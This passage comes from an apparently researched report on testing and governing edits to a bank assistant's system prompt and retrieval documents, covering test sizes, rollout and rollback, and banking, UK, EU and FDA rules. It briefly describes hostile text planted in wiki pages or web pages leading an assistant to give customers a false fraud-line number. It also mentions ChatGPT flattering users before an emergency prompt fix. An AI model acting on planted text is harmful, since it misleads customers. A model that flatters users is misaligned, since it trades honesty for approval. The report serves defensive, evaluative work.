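The fee correction could do serious harm, but it needs only a short test because it affects few questions and customers will be told the old charge until the bank releases the correction. In *Getting the GenAI balance right*, Barlow, Baggot and Worsley argue for a similar balance in credit scoring, with heavier validation for riskier and more complex retrieval systems. The bank should set the categories of change in advance, because an author in a hurry has a reason to call every edit minor.

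*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns these categories into release rules. A deployer writes down what the system must do, groups test questions by type of risk and sets a separate pass mark for each group, so a good overall average can't make up for a failure in one group. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time and cause no security violations.

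### Building the regression test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of cases that covers the most important tasks and every failure the organisation has already seen. Staff rerun the set after any change to the model, the prompt or how the retriever ranks passages, and after major updates to the corpus. They check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and don't require identical wording. In the bank's set, one case would be a question about closing an account ten days after opening it, and the answer would have to mention that closure is free within fourteen days.

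An overall score can hide answers that got worse, so *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compares results for groups of similar cases. Its software forms the groups, runs a few cases from each after a change, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have deteriorated. In tests on software repair, this found the affected groups sooner than checking them in random order. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for customer questions.

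Pass marks need care when a group of test cases is small. In Dingler's example, a prompt that summarises support tickets must rate severity correctly on at least 97% of 114 test tickets, which means at least 111. If each ticket runs once, a version with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 17% chance of passing, and one with a true accuracy of exactly 97% has about a 45% chance of failing. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition.

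### How many test cases a comparison needs

Suppose the assistant answers 70% of questions correctly and an edit lowers this to 67%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, known as 5% significance. On a bell curve, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard deviations. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per version is

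*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The bank can manage with far fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, then say nothing about which version is better. If the versions disagree on a share *d* of the questions, meaning that one is right and the other wrong, the number needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / 0.03²

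With *d* = 10%, this gives a test size of about 870. In a typical test that large, about 57 right answers would become wrong and 30 wrong answers would become right. The table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| Fall in accuracy from 70% | Separate questions for each version | Same questions, 10% disagreement | Same questions, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,200 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
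| 3 points | 3,750 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 1,370 | 310 | 630 |

A disagreement of 10% is a reasonable starting assumption. When Kübler and colleagues compressed models to reduce running costs, usually between 3% and 13% of answers changed between right and wrong. After a few tests, a bank can measure the rate for its own edits. To detect only deterioration, it can use the one-sided test that Kübler and colleagues recommend, which reduces the number of questions needed from about 870 to 690.

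Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that testing both models on the same questions typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. He also describes how people can underestimate the number needed if they take the figure that several common calculators give for separate samples and then apply a standard correction for using the same questions. In one example, this gives 515 cases when the right number is 1,028. A test half the required size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the fall it is meant to find.

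Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results never change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of them came out the same every time. The remaining questions included at least 85% of those whose results changed when they compressed the model. Dropping questions is riskier when testing prompt edits. A question about the fourteen-day rule might get the right answer every time for months, then start failing when someone limits the length of answers.

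### Why passing a small test proves little

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates what a 60-task test can detect. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six tasks must change for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A real change of five percentage points would produce a significant result only about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. A bank that tries 60 questions and finds no significant decline can therefore rule out a very large decline, but it may have missed a moderate one.

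Dingler reports a smaller trial in which a program used a language model to rewrite an instruction for sorting support tickets, testing each version on eight tickets. The original instruction sorted six correctly and the winning version sorted seven. But the winning version also contained some of the model's deliberations about how to write it, and it broke off in the middle of a guideline. Nothing in the process checked for this, so every later run used the faulty text. Someone who read the new prompt would probably have noticed the faults at once.

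A large test can also miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing, as Anthropic's did before the company released the length limit in Claude Code. Before testing each edit, the bank should therefore identify what the edit is likely to damage and add questions that check for it. For the two-sentence limit, the bank would add questions whose correct answers contain exceptions.

### Running the same question more than once

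Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the answer to a question can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed. Chishti and colleagues saw this when they ran each of their prompts three to five times. If the assistant answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two runs have a 32% chance of giving different results. Running each version only once would make many such differences look like effects of the edit. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing pass or fail with a required share of successful runs, such as 80%.

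Repeated runs reduce this noise but don't make the questions more varied. Let *B* stand for how much the edit's real effect varies from question to question, *W* for the randomness between runs, and *k* for the number of runs per question. To detect the same three-point fall, the bank needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*B* + *W*/*k*) / 0.03²

If *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.06, one run per question requires about 870 questions, as before. Five runs per question reduce that to about 450 questions but require about 2,260 answers from each version. Repeating runs is worthwhile when writing and checking reference answers costs more than running the model. Otherwise, it is better to spend the money on new questions.

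A few questions need to be run many times, however many questions the test contains. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong phone number for reporting fraud one time in 20. A single run will miss the error 95% of the time, and the bank needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Removing lines one at a time

If a new prompt does worse, the bank can delete one line, rerun the test and compare the results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example using a three-part arithmetic problem, with each version run five times. With all three parts, the model answered 1 every time. Without the request to convert the units, it answered 60 four times and 30 once. Removing the instruction to report a number smaller than the one it calculated made no difference, because the model had been ignoring it.

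That instruction could still do harm. In a run without the request to convert the units, the model followed it and answered 30. A line that seems useless may therefore start to matter after somebody edits another one. If two lines give the same instruction, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may change a great deal.

*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) applied the method to prompts for five datasets. Removing the instructions about answer format lowered scores by 0.035 on average, and removing the description of the model's role lowered them by 0.029. Differences this small are hard to measure for every line of a long prompt. With 40 lines and 870 questions, the bank would need almost 36,000 answers, and if no line had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 87%.

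Testing every pair of lines would require 780 more versions. In practice, the bank can remove the lines in the latest edit one at a time and save a full check for when performance has declined and nobody knows why. It should then retest any suspicious line on new questions.

### Releasing a change to a few customers first

Tests never cover every question customers ask, so the bank should first release the new version to a small share of customers. Each customer should stay on one version, because otherwise someone who asks the same question twice could get two different answers.

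Releasing a change to a small share of customers exposes large faults quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose 2,000 customers use the assistant each day, 5% of them get the new prompt, and 10% of conversations normally end with a request for a human adviser. If the new prompt doubles that rate, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting the increase within two days. If the rate rises only to 12%, the bank needs about three weeks to have the same chance. The small release therefore can't replace the regression test, in which both versions answer the same questions.

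The bank can get some of the same advantage from live questions by having the new version also answer them, without showing those answers to anyone. This works best for the first question of a conversation, because after that the customer is responding to what the old version wrote.

The bank also has to monitor the system's answers after release. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, warns that people who monitor a system that rarely fails become inattentive and start to trust it too much. He proposes having a second language model check answers against a list of specific statements that should be true of every acceptable answer, such as that a stated charge matches the bank's records, and sending doubtful answers to a person. Breeden, whose company works in AI monitoring, gives such monitoring priority over testing before release, partly because he believes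 that language models keep learning from new data while in use. However, a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, and the bank can test its own changes to prompts and documents before customers see them.

His advice on failure is sound even if one rejects that argument. A company should decide in advance which results will make it switch the system off, and keep an alternative ready. Without one, managers will be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running.

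### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback should restore a whole configuration that the bank has tested, because last month's prompt may not suit this month's model. The corpus needs an exception, because replacing a faulty Monday snapshot with Friday's would also bring back any wrong charge that staff corrected over the weekend. Staff should keep a list of urgent corrections and deletions and reapply them to every snapshot they restore.

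The bank must also clear saved answers and summaries, or the assistant may keep using text from the withdrawn version. The bank can then use the log to find customers who received answers under the faulty version's identifier and contact those who may have acted on them.

### Admitting documents to a curated corpus

Since staff can't read every new document, the bank has to control who adds documents and what information must come with them. Each folder should have an owner and a short list of people who may change it. Each document should list its author, its source, its effective and expiry dates, and the document it replaces. Software can reject a fee schedule that doesn't name the one it replaces, and can screen new documents for planted text. Staff then need to read only the few documents that determine many answers.

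Recording versions is useful only if the retriever uses them. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) show in *VersionRAG* that successive versions of a document are so similar that an ordinary retriever returns passages from other versions when a question is about one. Their system identifies which version a question is about and searches only that one. They tested it with four language models on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended British laws. Its best accuracy was 94.4%, on the software questions. Organising the documents by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary retrieval.

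A plain filter on version labels provided most of the benefit. It scored 85.5%, against 86.1% for the full system's graph of versions without its separate record of changes. That record helped mainly with questions about when something had changed. A bank could probably start with labels and a filter. Its customers won't name a document version, so the software would have to choose the current one, or the terms that applied when the customer opened the account.

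### Testing after each new index

The bank needs to know how much change to expect when it compares the passages retrieved for its fixed set of questions before and after each index build. Wang and Tallent added 1,980 documents to a collection of about 7,920, and on average 80% of the original top 50 results stayed in the top 50. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so roughly this much change would be expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. The original results that stayed in the top 50 kept the same order.

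The bank can use such figures to decide when checking a few new answers is enough and when to run the full regression test. It might run the full test if passages change for more than 10% of the fixed questions, or for any question about fraud or payments. It should always do so when it changes the embedding model, because the three models' results overlapped so little. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends testing retrieval separately before the whole system, which shows whether a wrong answer began with the search. It also warns that the same search may return different documents on different runs. Wang and Tallent found that common search methods can repeat their results exactly, so a bank that sees such variation should look for its cause.

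A fixed set of test questions becomes unreliable when documents change, because the right answers change too. If the early-closure charge rises from £25 to £50, a test that still expects £25 will mark the correct answer wrong. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, address this by editing a document and checking that the answer changes only when it should. Reformatting an irrelevant document should have no effect, a new figure should appear in the answer, and removing the only evidence should make the assistant say that it doesn't know.

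The study applied 11 kinds of change to five datasets, four of them financial, and produced more than 28,000 altered cases. The systems responded wrongly in 4.9% to 10.2% of them, depending on the dataset. The study's method for detecting these faults scored between 0.927 and 1, where 1 means catching every fault with no false alarms. The best standard measure of answer quality reached only 0.570. The faults were harder to fix than to find, and retrieving more passages, using a better model and adding a reranker together repaired 43.1% of them. The changes were artificial, so the failure rates don't predict how often a bank's own updates would cause errors.

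### Why the open web needs different controls

When an assistant searches the web, the bank can control only which sources the assistant uses and how it uses them. The bank can't take a snapshot of everything, and a page may change within hours of the bank approving it.

Besides restricting searches to a list of sites, the bank should save a copy of each page the model reads. Without that copy, it may be impossible to reconstruct an answer once the page has changed. The copies are also good test material, as are pages that staff have altered to include false or hostile text.

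Software can compare the telephone numbers, account numbers and charges in each answer with the bank's own records and block any that don't match. This would stop a false fraud-line number wherever it came from. It wouldn't stop bad advice in ordinary prose, so the bank may decide that answers on some subjects, such as how to make a payment, should never rely on the open web.

### Why a new model requires new tests

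When a bank switches to a new model, its earlier prompt tests are out of date even if the prompt hasn't changed. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Anthropic's small Haiku models behaved differently when asked to write Python code. Haiku 3 kept all the short tests embedded in the code's documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A team that upgraded from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 would have lost the embedded tests without changing its prompt.

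Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, but the models differed in how they formatted data. One wrapped its output in unrequested information, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Such differences can break the software that reads the output, even when the new model is better overall. The researchers ran the prompts by hand through a website, so the results illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

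Vendors can also change a service without changing its name. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Dingler notes that changes in formatting contributed to the fall, so it doesn't mean the model had become that much worse at programming. The bank's software would have been affected either way, so the bank should use a fixed model version where the vendor offers one and rerun a small test every day to detect unannounced changes.

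A model upgrade often comes with a new prompt, and changing both at once makes it hard to tell which one caused any difference. The bank can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt. The tests also show whether the new prompt harms customers still using the old model.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them

Chen and colleagues offer the broadest plan, in which developers treat prompts as software, from written requirements through version control, gradual release and monitoring. They illustrate the plan with an imaginary customer-support assistant and say they have neither built nor tested it.

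Dingler's proposal covers similar practices but concentrates on what makes a prompt testable. Dingler argues that without a written statement of what the prompt should do and a saved set of cases, nobody can define what it means for a new version to be worse. This is persuasive, and it explains why version control alone achieves so little, since a complete history of the prompt shows what changed but not whether the answers got worse.

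Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, is more concerned with who decides on prompts. He proposes that public bodies keep their prompts in a shared, versioned collection called Prompt Commons. It could be open to any registered contributor, or curated by maintainers who check each prompt against published rules. In its strictest form, designated community organisations could also block a prompt until a time-limited review settled their objection. A log would link every output to the prompt version that produced it.

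In Mushkani's pilot, one model judged 50 short cases about streets and public spaces, and 12 people from six groups rated how acceptable the results were to their group. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.35 for a prompt by a single author, 4.92 for curated prompts and 5.48 when organisations could also block prompts. Mushkani also reported that harmful outputs were fixed in 5.6 hours under the strictest form and 30.5 hours under the open one, but used invented incidents and assumed working procedures. A bank could adopt the log and the power to block a release, though it has less reason to seek a compromise between groups when the question is what a charge is.

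| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Promptware engineering (Chen and colleagues) | None; an imaginary example |
| Programmatic prompting (Dingler) | One trial with eight support tickets |
| Prompt Commons (Mushkani) | A pilot with 50 cases and 12 raters, plus invented incidents |
| Release rules by type of risk (Chishti and colleagues) | 25 prompts on seven models, run by hand |
| Retrieval by document version (Stuhlmann and colleagues) | 1,416 questions with four models |
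| Testing with altered documents (Kim and colleagues) | More than 28,000 altered cases from five datasets |
| Validation scaled to risk (Barlow and colleagues) | None reported |
| Monitoring ahead of validation (Breeden) | None reported for the framework as a whole |

The better-tested proposals are tools for particular problems with documents. None of these studies compared organisations that follow a full release procedure with those that don't, so nobody knows how many harmful changes such a procedure would stop.

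Cost may be one reason so few teams have tried. Dingler points out that ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, whereas every test of a prompt requires paid calls to a model. If the bank runs 870 questions through two versions and each answer takes three calls, testing one edit requires 5,220 calls, and a year of weekly edits requires about 271,000. Sorting edits by possible harm reduces the cost, because most spelling corrections then skip the full test.

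## What laws, regulators and standards require

Few rules mention system prompts, and those that do mostly call for records rather than tests. Broader duties to recheck a system after a "material" or "substantial" change may also apply to prompts and documents, but somebody has to decide which edits count. Under any set of rules, the bank needs to know whether the March edit that limited answers to two sentences and the fee schedule with the new early-closure charge are covered. It also needs to know what kind of change requires a new check and whether the checker must be independent of the author.

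### American banks after SR 11-7

While the 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve number SR 11-7) was in force, a bank that classified its assistant as a model could have sent the March edit back to its validators as a material change. But because the guidance required a model to produce quantitative output, a bank could also have treated the assistant as outside the guidance.

SR 26-2 replaced the earlier guidance on April 17, 2026. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions). In the same footnote, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool outside the guidance. A bank therefore still has to decide who approves a prompt edit, without instructions from the agencies on how to decide.

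Deleting the footnote would not bring the assistant into scope, because the new definition of a model is at least as narrow as the old one. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

A retriever's embedding model turns each question into numbers that the software uses to rank passages, but it generates no text. SR 26-2 applies to non-generative AI models, so a strict reader could argue that it covers the bank's search component but not the model that writes the answers. The agencies probably didn't have this kind of ranking in mind, but the text doesn't settle the point.

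SR 26-2 has little force even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank whose assistant misstates a charge to thousands of customers could also breach consumer law, whether or not SR 26-2 covers its model.

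A bank could still follow SR 26-2 voluntarily, and some of it suits prompts and documents fairly well. The agencies let the timing of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes. They normally expect validation before first use, but accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or monitors the model more closely. This exception would suit an emergency prompt edit like the one OpenAI made to reduce flattery in ChatGPT.

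They also judge how material a model is by its purpose and by how much depends on its output. A bank may only need to list and monitor immaterial models. By that standard, the fee schedule deserves far more attention than an article on ordering a new chequebook.

SR 26-2 puts the rigour of a review ahead of organisational structure, so the bank might be able to have a capable colleague from another product team review the March edit instead of sending it to a separate department.

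In April, the OCC also announced that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comment from banks and the public and may lead to new guidance, but creates no duties itself. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it. In June, Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to confront the risks, even without definitive guidance.

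### What bank examiners may now ask

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, is the closest thing to American guidance on banks' use of generative AI. It is a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks, and it covers uses including customer service. It applies to both ordinary and more advanced AI systems, since a recent executive order adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for both.

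The OCC (2026) bases its approach on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rule-based program that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Where a failure would have worse consequences, a bank may need tighter limits on what the system does on its own, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

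Under the OCC's framework, as summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, which data it may use and when a person must review its output. The bank may do this before deployment and after a material change, when it may also reassess the risk of each use. How often and how independently it validates the system may depend on how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary between runs, and whether the vendor keeps updating the model.

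The framework treats prompts and embeddings as kinds of data. Under data governance, a bank may consider new data created through prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs, along with the data it feeds into the system. This gives an examiner a reason to ask where the fee schedule came from and who can change it. It is a weaker basis for asking who approved the March edit, because "prompts" here may mean only what customers type. The section on material changes is a better basis for that question, if the examiner agrees that the edit was material.

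The repeated "may" is deliberate. Morrison Foerster point out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It describes what an examiner might ask, which can still influence what banks do, because few want to be unable to answer.

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that questions about AI had already become part of routine bank examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts to contain the risks.

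State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A small bank may therefore still have to explain its assistant to an examiner, even if SR 26-2 was not written for it.

### A broader definition at the Bank of England

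The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the American one but covers qualitative as well as quantitative output. An assistant that answers in prose can therefore count as a model under the British definition but not under the American one.

If the assistant counts as a model, the rest of SS1/23 applies to much more than the weights. Independent reviewers should examine all of a model's components, including its inputs, and material changes need approval. The system prompt and the fee schedule help determine the output, so leaving them out of the review would be hard to justify.

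SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller ones. It was written before most banks had such assistants, and it contains nothing specific about system prompts. It also lets each bank define a material change, so a bank could have a thorough validation policy that still treated the two-sentence limit as a change of style rather than a material one.

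### Security codes that name system prompts

The clearest reference to system prompts is in the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025), which sets out 13 principles for organisations that build or run AI systems. The code is voluntary, but a business that adopts it has to follow the provisions marked as required, according to National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. Other provisions are recommended or optional.

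DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard by submitting it to the European standards body ETSI, and said it would later update the code to match ETSI's version. ETSI adopted that version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December 2025, with almost the same wording as the code. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to make it a national standard by publishing or endorsing it, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

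Both texts recommend that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. A separate provision requires an audit trail covering the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts". A company could hardly document a prompt's lifecycle without recording its changes, so it may not matter much in practice that the first provision is only a recommendation. The bank would count as a developer as well as an operator, because it wrote the prompt and ETSI counts businesses that adapt an AI system as developers.

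Records are not tests, but other provisions do call for checks:

| Provision | Status for those who adopt the standard |
|---|---|
| Review security risks when a setting or configuration option is added or updated | Required |
| Test the system before deploying it | Required |
| Use independent testers with relevant skills for security testing | Recommended |
| Treat a major system update like a new model version and repeat the security tests | Recommended |
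| Be able to restore a known good state | Recommended |

The March edit probably triggers the required risk review, because the provision on audit logs refers to "system prompts or other model configuration", which suggests that a prompt is a form of configuration. But the review concerns security, and a two-sentence limit doesn't help an attacker, so the edit would pass and customers would still not hear that closure is free within fourteen days. A bank that relied on the standard alone could therefore comply fully and still release a harmful edit.

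ETSI recommends, but does not require, repeating the full security tests after a "major" update, a term it does not define. It applies the term to updates of the AI system, not just to new weights, so a complete rewrite of the system prompt could qualify. This provision comes closest to treating a prompt like a model for validation.

The ETSI standard covers retrieval corpora less well. It defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, so a false help article planted in the bank's wiki falls outside the definition. Other provisions partly fill the gap, because developers and operators must design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, assess the risks of connecting them to data sources, and keep their assets under version control.

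The standard also gives duties to "data custodians", who control permissions and the integrity of the data a system needs. The owner of the folder that holds the fee schedule fits that description but may not know it.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. A "substantial modification" is a change made after the system's release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk uses or alters its intended purpose. The definition is not limited to changes to the weights.

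The definition depends on a change's effects, so a change to a prompt could meet it. Suppose the bank's product manager adds a line telling the assistant to estimate whether each customer would qualify for a loan. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, whereas answering questions about savings accounts is not. Adding that line could therefore give the bank the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider, even though the model is unchanged.

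The savings assistant is probably not high-risk, so the two-sentence limit would not trigger the duty to reassess it after a substantial modification, however many customers received incomplete answers.

The Act also covers some of what a high-risk system's retrieval corpus contains. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which describes retrieved passages well. An expired fee schedule, for example, would be hard to defend as relevant to a question about today's charge.

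For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need an independent checker. A bank that built its own credit assistant would in effect certify its own prompt, though regulators could later inspect the work.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

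### The compute test for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind the bank's assistant. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer has duties such as complying with copyright law. A company whose modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may become the provider of a new model and take on duties for it.

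The Commission uses training compute, the number of operations used in training, to judge whether a modification significantly changes a model. It generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

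A prompt edit involves no training, so it uses none of this compute. Adding a document to the corpus uses a little computing time for the embedding, but that isn't training either. Even a bank that trained the model on its documents would come nowhere near the threshold. Training compute is roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training an existing model further doesn't change its number of weights, so the compute used, relative to the original training, depends only on the number of tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the bank would need to train on 5 trillion to use a third as much compute. If its corpus has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all, it would have to train on the whole corpus 500,000 times to reach that threshold.

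Behaviour can change without any training at all, as it did when Cartagena and Teixeira added three safety sentences to a system prompt.

The compute test is still a reasonable way to decide who has the paperwork of a model developer, since a business that only edits a chatbot's greeting shouldn't have to do it. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to keep most fine-tuning and minor changes free of a provider's obligations. But the bank would be wrong to conclude that its customers are still using the system it tested in January just because it hasn't legally created a new model.

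### Approving changes in advance

American rules for medical devices handle frequent changes differently. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software updated every few months, this could mean repeated applications. Since late 2022, the law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

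The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI divides a manufacturer's plan for future changes into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can release a change without a new application if it falls within the plan and passes the agreed tests. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal rules.

These plans grew out of work on retraining models, but the law refers to changes to a device, so a plan could in principle cover edits to a prompt or a set of reference documents. The FDA would be unlikely to accept a plan that allowed unrestricted edits, because nobody could assess their risks in advance. It might accept one that allowed a manufacturer to replace a clinical guideline with its next official edition, provided the device still answered a fixed set of questions correctly.

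The arrangement also divides the checking usefully, because an independent body examines the limits and tests once and the manufacturer then applies them to each change. A bank could do the same voluntarily. Its validation team would approve a plan for fee schedules, stating who may upload one, which questions to rerun and what score is good enough. The department that sets the charges could then release a new schedule the same day. The two-sentence limit would fall outside such a plan and need its own review.

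### Disclosing prompts to the US government

US federal purchasing rules also mention system prompts. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can partly show this by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

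The choice makes sense because a prompt is easy to read and can change a model's political answers, as the replay of Grok's old prompts showed. But the order treats the prompt as evidence about a product at the time of sale. It doesn't require anyone to test later edits or independently review them, so a vendor could disclose a neutral prompt in March and use a different one in April. To prevent this, an agency would have to require notice of changes in its contract.

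### Why these rules miss changes to text

Rules need triggers that officials can recognise, but the easiest ones to recognise are poor measures of behaviour. Training compute measures the work that went into a change, not its effect. The American requirement for quantitative estimates made sense when banks' models produced prices and default rates, and it is still a sensible limit for a rule about financial losses. But it excludes the bank's assistant because of the form of its answers, even though a wrong charge costs the customer the same in a sentence as in a table.

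Definitions based on training also leave out the retrieval corpus. In ETSI's sense, a false document is data poisoning if it enters the training data, but not if it enters the retrieval corpus. This distinction hardly mattered for models trained on fixed datasets, but it now separates two attacks that can lead a system to give a customer the same false phone number.

Triggers based on effects, such as "material change", avoid these problems, but the bank can't know whether the March edit is material until it tests the edit. Such a rule works only if every change gets a basic test before anyone classifies it.

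Small changes can also add up without any of them being material. Suppose the bank edits its prompt every week, and each edit spoils 0.5% of the answers that were still right. If nobody repairs them, the share spoiled after a year is

1 − 0.995<sup>52</sup> ≈ 23%

No single edit would cross a threshold of, say, three percentage points, so the bank could miss the combined effect of many edits. It can avoid this by comparing each new version with the one its validators last approved, as well as with last week's.

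### Why regulators have held back

The American banking agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley interprets this to mean that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Detailed rules do become outdated. If a regulator had prescribed tests for the chatbots of 2023, the rules would have said little about assistants that compose their own searches, and banks might still be paying for the tests.

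Regulators also want to avoid overburdening banks. The OCC said in April that its older guidance should not be read as requiring community banks to validate their models every year. In November, it cited an executive order in support of AI adoption and fewer undue burdens on banks. The agencies add that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another because banks differ so much. A rule strict enough for an assistant that moves money would be excessive for one that helps staff find the holiday policy.

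Critics reply that the risks are arising before the guidance does. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

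The speed of change is a convincing argument against requiring detailed tests, but a much weaker one against requiring basic records. A duty to keep every version of a system prompt, and to note who changed it and why, doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would have suited the models of 2023 and will probably suit the next ones. It also takes little work to meet, since ordinary software tools store old versions automatically. The British and European security texts state such a provision in a sentence, though only as a recommendation.

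Mandatory independent review is harder to justify on these grounds. A review would cost far more than a log, and a regulator that required review of every prompt edit would need evidence that reviewers catch faults that authors miss.

| Rules | Do they cover prompts or documents? | What triggers a new check? | Must the checker be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US banks, until April 2026) | Only if the assistant counted as a quantitative model | Material change | Yes, for part of the work |
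| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No, generative AI is excluded | Left to the bank | Left to the bank |
| OCC framework for examiners | Yes, mainly as data | Material change | More so for riskier uses |
| SS1/23 (some UK banks) | Not by name, but the definition is broad enough | Material change | Yes |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Prompts by name, documents indirectly | Changed configuration or a major update | Recommended for security tests |
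| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not by name, but the whole system counts | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Not for most listed uses |
| EU compute test | No | Training with over a third of the original compute | No |
| FDA change control plans | Possibly, if the plan includes them | Change outside the plan | The FDA approves the plan, the maker runs the tests |
| US procurement order of July 2025 | Prompts, as one form of disclosure | None | No |

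## Does review by someone independent catch more faults?

A bank might have three reasons for asking someone other than the product manager to review her March edit. A reviewer may find faults she missed, such as answers that no longer mention free closure in the first fourteen days. Requiring a second approval may stop an employee from changing the prompt without permission or for their own benefit. And if the edit does harm, the bank can establish who approved it and on what evidence. The evidence for these three benefits differs a great deal, though people often argue for independence as if they were one.

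### Whether people notice planted text

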